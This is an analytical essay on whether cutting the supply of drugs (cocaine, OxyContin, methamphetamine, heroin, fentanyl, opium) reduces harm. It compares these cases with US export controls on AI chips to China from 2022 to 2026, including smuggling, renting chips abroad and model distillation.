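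That comparison has the advantage of not requiring the elasticity. If violence rises in the months after large seizures, and mostly where cartels compete, the seizures are probably causing it, though not necessarily through revenue. A cartel may have paid for cocaine that the police then seized, or still owe money for it, and Goldstein's interviews show how violently people in the trade can settle such debts. Castillo and colleagues assume that Colombian seizures affect Mexico only by making cocaine scarce, and a dispute over a lost shipment would violate that assumption.

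### Crackdowns and new routes

Scarcity can explain at most a small part of Mexico's violence. The Mexican government's own campaign against the cartels is a better candidate for the main cause. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) studied that campaign by comparing towns where the PAN's candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where the candidate narrowly lost. PAN mayors were more likely to help the federal government crack down. Luck partly decides very close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike, and Dell found that they had similar characteristics and similar trends in violence before the elections.

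After a PAN mayor took office, there were 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 inhabitants a year than after another party's candidate won. Drug-related violence rose to 5.5 times its earlier level where the PAN narrowly won and doubled where it narrowly lost. More than 85% of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increases were concentrated in the towns probably most valuable to them.

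Dell attributes the violence to rivals trying to take over a town after a crackdown weakens the group that controls it. Criminals there probably earn less during the crackdown, but control of the town may be worth a lot afterward. Enforcement can therefore increase violence even if it does not raise anyone's current revenue. This mechanism differs from scarcity, and a government could trigger it without making drugs harder to buy.

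Dell also predicted which other towns traffickers would start to pass through after a narrow PAN victory in one town. She assumed that the victory closed that town to them and that they took the cheapest route by road from the place of production to the US border or a port. When a town acquired a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by about 18%, and the chance of a drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%.

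These predictions are for marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine made in Mexico. Cocaine usually arrives by small boat at changing points on the Pacific coast, so Dell could not model its routes in the same way. Instead, she used cocaine seizures to check whether police along the new routes had simply begun to search harder. If they had, they would have found more cocaine too, but cocaine seizures there did not change, so the other drugs had apparently moved.

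The evidence that crackdowns displaced violence is weaker than the evidence that they displaced drugs. In the simplest version of the model, the effect on killings is no longer statistically significant without the towns next to a narrow PAN victory, but it remains significant in a version where traffickers try to avoid congested routes. Dell estimates that crackdowns caused an increase in violence where the government intervened that was about 30 times as large as the increase in other towns, although the model will have missed some of the latter.

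Mexico had other problems in these years. A later paper by Dell and her co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The real China shock came to Mexico* (2019), found that factory job losses from Chinese competition increased cocaine trafficking and violence, especially where international criminal organisations were present. The American rifles that went on sale across the border in 2004 may also have made cartel fights deadlier. A large drug trade does not have to be violent. The Center for Global Development, an American research organisation, notes that Morocco and Turkey are major centres of the trade but have very low homicide rates. A shortage of cocaine is probably much more dangerous in a country where armed groups are already competing and the police solve few murders.

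### Coca production moves to Colombia

Colombia had refined and exported cocaine since the 1970s, but until the early 1990s most of the coca came from Peru and Bolivia. Small planes carried coca paste, a partly processed form of the drug, to Colombian refineries. From 1992 the Peruvian military attacked jungle airstrips and suspect planes, and in 1994 Colombia also began shooting such planes down. Angrist and Kugler (2008), in *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?*, used the closure of this "air bridge" to study how growing coca affects a region.

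Cutting the link made coca harder to sell in Peru. An American commander testified that the price of the product being shipped fell by 50% overall and by up to 80% in some areas. But in the Colombian department of Guaviare, the price of coca base, the next stage of processing after paste, more than doubled between 1992 and 1994, and farmers planted more coca. By 1997 Colombia's potential coca production had overtaken Peru's. Angrist and Kugler find no sign that the campaign reduced the total supply of cocaine.

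To measure the effects, Angrist and Kugler compared Colombian departments that already grew substantial amounts of coca in 1994 with those that did not. Rural areas in the coca-growing departments became considerably more violent, while cities changed little. The economic gains were modest, mainly higher earnings for the self-employed and more work for teenage boys. In the working-paper version, they report that violence accelerated more in departments where guerrillas were already present. The guerrillas and their paramilitary opponents taxed the trade, so much of the new income probably went to these armed groups.

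The Colombian case is clearer evidence than the Mexican one that drug revenue can cause violence. Both the price and the quantity of Colombian coca went up, so revenue must have risen whatever the elasticity of demand. But the study covers only Colombia. If Peru and Bolivia became safer when they lost the coca business, the total increase in violence would be smaller than the Colombian results imply.

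Enforcement has displaced the drug trade in other places too. Traffickers shifted to Mexico after US authorities stepped up enforcement in the Caribbean, according to Castillo and colleagues. Dell cites descriptive evidence that when Colombia eradicated large areas of coca in the 2000s, cultivation expanded again in Peru and Bolivia and the total area stayed the same. A government can therefore reduce coca growing within its borders without reducing the supply of cocaine to buyers.

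### When more cocaine leads to more violence

A recent study of a coca boom is the most direct challenge to the idea that scarcity causes violence. In May 2014 the Colombian government unexpectedly announced that it would pay coca farmers to switch to legal crops. It did not start the payments until 2017, and in the meantime many farmers seem to have planted more coca in the hope of receiving them. By 2018 Colombia had a record 171,000 hectares of coca.

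In *There Will Be Blood*, Campo and Maggio (2025) mapped likely trafficking routes from the coca fields to the nearest major exit point and estimated how much cocaine passed along each. They excluded municipalities that had grown coca, so their results concern only transport. A 1% increase in trafficked cocaine raised the homicide rate by 0.066 per 100,000 people. Given how fast the trade was growing, this amounts to about 2.3 more homicides per 100,000 each year, or 10% of the average rate. The effect was largest where several criminal groups competed. Local economic activity, measured by the brightness of lights at night, did not change significantly.

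One study concludes that reducing the supply of cocaine might substantially reduce violence in Colombia at no net economic cost to the population. But if demand is inelastic, a glut should have lowered revenue and left traffickers with less to fight over.

Both results could be right. Castillo and colleagues measured the effect of shortages lasting a month or so, while the Colombian boom lasted years, long enough for demand to respond more to price. Place also matters, because a larger harvest gives Colombian gangs more cargo to steal, guard or tax on its way to the coast, even if each kilo is worth less when it reaches the United States. A cut in coca growing might therefore make Colombia's roads safer while raising the value of the cocaine that still gets to Mexico.

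Campo and Maggio's conclusion also warrants caution. Their measure of cocaine traffic is a prediction, because nobody can observe how much moves along a road, although randomly reshuffling that measure among municipalities 10,000 times never reproduced their result. During the same years, the FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla group, signed a peace agreement and withdrew from territory, leaving it for other groups to contest. And as with the American assault weapons ban, a study of what happened when supply increased cannot show that cutting it again would undo the damage, since criminal groups that grew rich in the boom might fight harder over what was left.

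### Harm avoided among users

Deaths in Mexico and Colombia are only part of the effect of seizing cocaine. A seizure may save lives in the United States if it keeps the drug from people who would have overdosed, become addicted or attacked someone while intoxicated, but none of these studies counts those lives.

How much a cocaine shortage benefits users depends largely on the price elasticity of demand. When demand is inelastic, a shortage raises traffickers' revenue and barely reduces use, so violence is most likely when users benefit least. Dell cites an estimate that a 15-fold increase in imprisonment for drug offences in the United States between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5% to 15%. With an elasticity of −0.5, that would have cut consumption by 2.5% to 7.5%. Harm could have fallen by more than this if high prices put off people who were about to start, or by less if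 the heaviest users kept buying. Some users may also have switched to another drug.

Mexico had about 16,600 more homicides in 2010 than in 2007. If the cocaine shortage caused 10% to 14% of that increase, it led to roughly 1,700 to 2,300 additional deaths in 2010. To have saved lives overall, the shortage would have had to prevent at least that many deaths that year among cocaine users and the people around them. That is not impossible, but most of the people it saved would have been Americans, while the additional deaths were in Mexico.

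## Opioids and methamphetamine: what users did when a supply was cut

For opioids and methamphetamine, researchers have mostly counted harm to users rather than killings among traffickers. Death certificates and hospital records show what happened to users after several sudden cuts in supply, and sometimes what they took instead.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill releases its dose over 12 hours, so it holds a lot of the drug, 10 to 80 milligrams compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone pill (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018, *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*). People who crushed an OxyContin pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pills and replaced them with a version that turned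 gummy when crushed. The price stayed the same, and patients who swallowed the pills as directed still got pain relief.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) points out that Purdue was the only legal producer, so no competitor could supply the old pills. Users had to find a way around the new pill, take something else or stop. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years the heroin death rate, which had been fairly steady for a decade, rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

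Alpert and colleagues compared states to test whether the new pill caused the rise in heroin deaths. National figures can't show this, because states were also passing laws against careless prescribing. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common.

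The study used the difference-in-differences method, as in the study of American rifles and Mexican homicides, to estimate how closely heroin deaths followed earlier misuse. Before 2010 the two were almost unrelated. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a fall in misuse of 0.8 percentage points. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for every percentage point by which the reformulation reduced misuse.

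Several checks support this result. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and cocaine deaths did not follow the same pattern. Leaving out Florida, which was closing its "pill mills" (clinics that sold opioids freely), hardly changed the estimate. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the reformulation may explain up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less reliable because it relies on an estimate for a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

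Evans and colleagues used monthly and quarterly data to find when trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. For each possible date between 2009 and 2011, they fitted separate curves to the data before and after it, then chose the date with the strongest evidence of a break. This was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downward break at that time, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

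Neither study found a net fall in deaths. In Alpert and colleagues' data, deaths from prescription opioids appear to have fallen, but additional deaths from heroin, and perhaps from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, offset the gain. Both studies sometimes overstate this offset. Evans and colleagues write in their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their test only fails to rule that out. The evidence that heroin deaths rose is much better than the evidence on total deaths, which is imprecise and could have missed a modest change in either direction.

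Evans and colleagues also divided states into four groups by whether their oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the reformulation. The combined death rate for opioids and heroin grew more slowly afterwards in every group except the one with high levels of both. Among states with high oxycodone use, those with little heroin did significantly better than those with a lot of it. The reformulated pill may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find, although earlier heroin deaths are only a rough measure of how easily people could buy it.

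The additional heroin deaths were concentrated among white people, men and those aged 25 to 64. According to both studies, the benefits could grow over time if fewer people start misusing pills, but Evans and colleagues' rough estimate of the long-run gain is only about 120 fewer deaths a year.

### Methamphetamine precursors

Methamphetamine makers depend on precursors, the chemicals from which they make the drug. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these chemicals, which a small number of distributors dominated. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects:

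| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

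Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, so the hospital figures probably reflect a real drop in use. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, and robberies may have increased. An increase would fit Goldstein's idea that some users rob people to pay for an expensive drug.

*Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), an editorial in the journal *Addiction*, discusses a study by Cunningham and Liu of four precursor regulations. Those of 1989, 1995 and 1997 each sharply reduced methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states. The other failed, which the editorial attributes to poor targeting. Precursor controls can evidently work more than once, but governments may have to keep adding new ones as producers adapt.

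Later laws targeted small laboratories that made methamphetamine from cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that state limits on sales of these medicines reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription for the medicines. Such a law can also reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the drug's price and suggest that production may move out of state.

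Such a law may still be worthwhile for the neighbours, since home laboratories catch fire and leave toxic waste. Moore and Pacula note that people who neither use nor sell drugs suffer much of the harm from drug epidemics. Closing a laboratory can protect some of these people even if users buy as much as before.

### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia around the start of 2001, and the shortage persisted. Opioid overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell by 59%, from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001, according to official figures. Deaths stayed near the lower level for several years.

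Some people who injected heroin switched to cocaine or methamphetamine. These drugs caused other harms, including psychosis, but these did not come close to offsetting the fall in heroin deaths. Neither drug relieves opioid withdrawal, so neither is as close a substitute for heroin as heroin was for OxyContin. Australia also had an established methadone programme, which offered users a legal opioid that prevents withdrawal.

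Experts disagree about what caused the shortage. Australian police had broken up several large importing groups, but poor poppy harvests in Myanmar and a shift by Asian traffickers to methamphetamine may also have contributed. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that a lasting shortage can save lives, but weaker evidence that police can create one.

### Did a fentanyl shortage reduce American deaths?

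During the 2010s, fentanyl largely replaced heroin in the United States. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Reuter, Caulkins and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) suggests that much of the fall came from a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, possibly because of actions by the government of China, where Mexican producers get many of their precursor chemicals.

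Researchers combined government data with Reddit posts. Fentanyl's purity and US overdose deaths fell at about the same time, according to Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026), and more Reddit users mentioned a "drought". Deaths also fell in Canada, which suggests a shared cause. Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* adds that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had seen signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to get some key precursors because certain Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them.

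Caulkins and Reuter, in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, mention rival explanations for the fall in deaths, including better public health policy, increased enforcement and the earlier deaths of so many fentanyl users. If the people at greatest risk have already died, fewer remain to overdose even if the drug is unchanged. Wider distribution of naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose, would also reduce deaths. Neither of these would make fentanyl less pure, but both could have added to the effect of weaker fentanyl. The falls in purity and deaths do not show how much each factor contributed.

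Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that lower purity is not the same as reduced supply. Dealers could be selling just as many bags with less fentanyl in each. This objection matters when judging whether Chinese controls deserve the credit. It matters less when explaining why fewer people died, because a weaker bag is less likely to kill, whatever the dealer's reason for diluting it.

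Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, notes that the researchers cannot explain why the effect of the precursor controls has lasted, since traffickers could look for other chemicals or turn to suppliers in countries such as India. By comparison, methamphetamine producers recovered from the 1995 cut within 18 months.

The University of Maryland, where Reuter teaches, announced that a supply disruption had "likely" driven the reversal, rather than treatment or prevention in the United States. The *Science* paper's summary is more cautious. There is good evidence that fentanyl became weaker, and this very plausibly saved many lives, but China's role in the change remains uncertain.

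If the explanation is right, the harms of this cut were also distributed differently from those of a street crackdown. The researchers told Axios that controlling supply need not involve arresting many retail dealers, and that street-level enforcement can disproportionately affect particular racial groups. Users still face new risks from whatever replaces fentanyl. After a cluster of overdoses in Philadelphia, a local drug-checking programme found little or no fentanyl in the samples but large amounts of other substances, PhillyVoice reported. Nobody died in that cluster, but a different mixture might be more dangerous.

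### Afghanistan's opium ban

The Taliban banned opium poppy growing in April 2022. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the area under poppy in Afghanistan fell from 233,000 hectares that year to 10,800 in 2023. The area was 12,800 hectares in 2024 and 10,200 in 2025, so the ban has held for three harvests. Estimated opium production fell from 6,200 tonnes in 2022 to 296 in 2025.

Afghan farmers bore much of the cost, since few other crops pay as well. Heroin users abroad have felt the ban less, because traders had large stocks of opium from earlier harvests. Myanmar has overtaken Afghanistan as the largest opium producer. Its poppy area grew by 17% in 2025 to about 53,100 hectares, which is far too little to replace the lost Afghan land. The UN agency also warns that trafficking groups in the region are turning to synthetic drugs, especially methamphetamine. Until the stocks run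 out, it will be hard to tell whether the ban reduces overdoses or pushes users towards something stronger than heroin.

### The iron law of prohibition

Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal marijuana, coined the phrase "the iron law of prohibition" in 1986 for the claim that stricter enforcement leads to stronger drugs. The reasoning is that a smuggler's costs and risks depend mainly on the bulk of what he carries, so he does better to carry a stronger drug that takes up less space.

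Suppose that 50 millilitres of pure alcohol costs $1 to produce, whether as a litre of beer or an eighth of a litre of spirits. If alcohol becomes illegal and smuggling costs $4 a litre, the same amount of alcohol costs $5 as beer but $1.50 as spirits, so some beer drinkers will switch to spirits.

The spread of fentanyl fits this reasoning well. Evans and colleagues describe it as 50 times stronger than heroin, so a smuggler needs to carry only about a fiftieth of the weight. They also suggest that dealers may have added fentanyl to heroin to stretch their supplies where demand was growing fastest. The OxyContin reformulation could have hastened fentanyl's arrival by pushing more people to heroin. But prohibition can't be enough on its own to cause the spread, because Australia also bans heroin and fentanyl has not taken over the market there.

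Other cases contradict the law, at least in its simplest form. Methamphetamine became much less pure after the 1995 action, and fentanyl seems to have become weaker from 2023. The effect on strength probably depends on which cost the control raises. A shortage of precursors makes each gram of the active drug more expensive, so dealers dilute it. In the example, if the extra $4 applied to every 50 millilitres of pure alcohol instead of every litre of drink, that amount of alcohol would cost $5 in either beer or spirits, and spirits would have no advantage.

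The iron law therefore applies best to searches at borders and on roads. Even precursor controls could lead to a stronger drug if chemists respond by making a different one, such as a nitazene. Some of these synthetic opioids are stronger than fentanyl.

### Why some cuts saved lives

The danger of the substitute can matter as much as the number of people who switch to it. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. If 1,000 people stop misusing pills, there should be 1.5 fewer deaths a year. But if 300 of them take up heroin, 1.5 expected heroin deaths cancel that benefit, even though the other 700 have given up opioids.

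The actual share of users who switched to heroin may have been close to the break-even share of 30%. In a survey of people entering treatment that both OxyContin studies cite, about a third said they had switched drugs in response to the new pill, and about 70% of those had chosen heroin, or roughly 23% of everyone surveyed. People in treatment are probably heavier users than most, however. If fentanyl then doubled the death rate among heroin users, the break-even share would fall to 15%.

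Alpert and colleagues suggest that policies covering a drug and its substitutes might work better than restricting one product. Such a policy would have been difficult in 2010 because heroin was already illegal and dealers were selling it anyway. Australia's shortage was more effective partly because it removed the drug heavy users would otherwise have turned to.

The benefit of a temporary cut depends on how quickly supply recovers. If hospital admissions for methamphetamine fell by half in 1995 and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the cut prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Australia's fall in deaths was only slightly larger in percentage terms, but it lasted for years. The return of supply can also be dangerous, because users who have gone without an opioid lose their tolerance and may overdose on what used to be a normal dose.

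A shortage also gives users a reason to seek treatment, and governments some time to provide more of it. For each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, Alpert and colleagues found about 51 more heroin treatment admissions per 100,000 people in 2012, compared with 1.7 more deaths. Many of the people who moved to heroin evidently reached treatment. None of these studies compared areas with similar shortages but different treatment capacity, so how many lives additional treatment would have saved is unknown.

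## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The American crackdown on methamphetamine precursors worked for a while because a few distributors dominated the supply. The market for advanced AI chips is also concentrated. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best ones, and unlike methamphetamine, they can't be made in a home laboratory. If restricting any ingredient of AI works, restricting chips should. But hospitals don't record whether AI chips contributed to an injury, so researchers have mostly measured the number of chips, computing power and the test scores of AI models.

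### From the first controls to the rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia then needed a licence to sell its A100 chip to Chinese buyers. BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

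In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the rule applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and to some weaker ones. TPP is how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers now use as a unit of computing power, has a TPP of about 15,800. The rule also put some model weights under export control. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

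Policy on weaker chips changed direction several times. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, which was designed to stay within the limits, before BIS required a licence for it in April 2025. Those imports were equal to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. This made sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, possible. The conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and proof that the sales will not disadvantage American buyers, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

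Even so, Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia's best chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, the figure in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule counts data centres that pool their resources as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work over several sites. The rule also covers an operator that already has the chips and later takes on Chinese customers, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

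The rule exempts data centres that give these companies computing power only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now face such a requirement. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but it is stricter on shipment size. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send more than twice the new threshold without a licence.

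ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. BIS had previously advised that export rules do not apply to renting out computing power, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Congress has considered but not passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already barred some of these rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) ridicules this claim as a retroactive ban.

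By early December 2026 the rule was still in force, but it was too soon to see much effect. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS had not explained how it would judge their applications. Politics may matter as much as the rule's wording. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later with President Trump's help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes US policy as caught between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere between the two.

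The effects of the export controls are hard to measure because US rules tightened, loosened and tightened again within four years, while Chinese import policy was also changing. Researchers therefore have no single, abrupt change in supply to study, as they did when Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Building on that work, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

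Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting that total for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

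The range may well be too narrow. Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from each, and acknowledges that this narrows the range. The first method also assumes that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure that Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Some of the same cases feed into both methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

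Independent trade data suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asian middlemen.

In the largest US prosecution, which has not been decided, the government accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. In what appears to be the same case, a US officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check on a company's servers. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a republished Wall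 Street Journal article, reports that someone had moved the stickers from the real servers to dummies.

Singapore-based Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, mostly from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation, as 111,000 H100-equivalents, about two fifths of all the alleged diversion in its database. It allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

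Smuggling chips is in some ways easier than smuggling cocaine. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so only getting them there is risky. Epoch AI puts resale prices at roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A well-funded company can afford that, but it may not be able to find tens of thousands of matching chips.

### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Renting foreign chips became about as important to China as smuggling them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China got 24% of its AI computing power from rented chips and 22% from smuggled ones, according to Mint. The institute put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast that it would reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. The forecast came before the November rule and assumed that rented computing power would grow from 1 million to 2.8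 million H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of the total computing power. The share rises to a third if one counts only computing power that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's April estimate was over a third of the total, and the lower figure comes from a new model of China's supply. All these shares are probably rough, since the estimate changed that much in seven months.

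If the November rule works, some of the chips in Malaysia will go to American customers. But people in the industry told the Journal that some smaller operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. That would leave the US government worse off, because operators in Malaysia can cut off customers when the rules change, and some have written this into their contracts, but nobody outside China can switch off a chip once it is there. The OxyContin reformulation similarly pushed some users from a legal product to an illegal one that was harder to control.

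The US government is hiring more people to prevent this. It had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. Until recently one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia.

Chinese chips are a much weaker substitute for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and with only Chinese-made HBM its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar figure for 2026 on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, and projects a drop to 2% in 2027. It attributes the gap to export controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept China's main chip manufacturer on an older production process.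 The controls on memory and equipment may therefore do more to prolong the shortage than the controls on finished chips, which can be smuggled.

Critics reply that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers by driving customers to them. AgentScout (2026), summarising an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Chinese suppliers had about 10% of their home market for AI chips in 2023 and should reach 50% in 2026. But removing foreign chips from a market raises the domestic share even if domestic firms make no more than before. The critics have a better argument about the long run, because Huawei now has a guaranteed market and government backing, and it says its next training chip will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

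### Training with less

A developer who cannot get more chips can try to use its existing ones more efficiently. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed that training had cost $6 million. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites a commentary that attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency to the export controls and tight financing. The policy researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese firms and officials care more about efficient models and wide adoption than about reaching the most powerful AI first, partly because computing power is scarce and partly because of government priorities.

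Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute thinks distillation of American models closes roughly half the expected gap, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The Chinese government has rejected American accusations of aggressive distillation.

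The size of the effect is uncertain because published research, skilled staff or better data could also explain why the lead is shorter than the difference in computing power suggests. Chip controls do little to stop distillation, which requires only the other model's answers and enough computing power to train on them.

### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

The signs of a shortage are fairly strong. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, came close to the limit of its servers and paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. ChinaTalk cites an analysis suggesting that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle. They would have little reason to do so if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful. After the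 November rule, several Chinese developers were lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investor site relaying ABC News. That is very soon for the rule to have had such an effect, so I would not put much weight on this report.

Sceptics compare the models instead. On Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March 2026. People often quote this lead as 2.7%, a figure that means little because the scale has no natural zero. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is a small advantage, though it may understate the gap on difficult work. Heffernan also mentions a joint US and British assessment that found Kimi K3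 significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

Sceptics and supporters of the controls can both be right about the facts, but they disagree about why the gap between American and Chinese AI is small. Sceptics think that engineering can largely replace computing power, so tighter controls would achieve little. On the supporters' side, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese developers keep up only with American help. On that view, the controls have leaked badly so far but would work if the government closed the leaks. The November rule offers a test. ChinaTalk expects it to add about six months to the American lead if BIS enforces it. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips and are still only six months behind at the end of 2027, the sceptics will have the better case.

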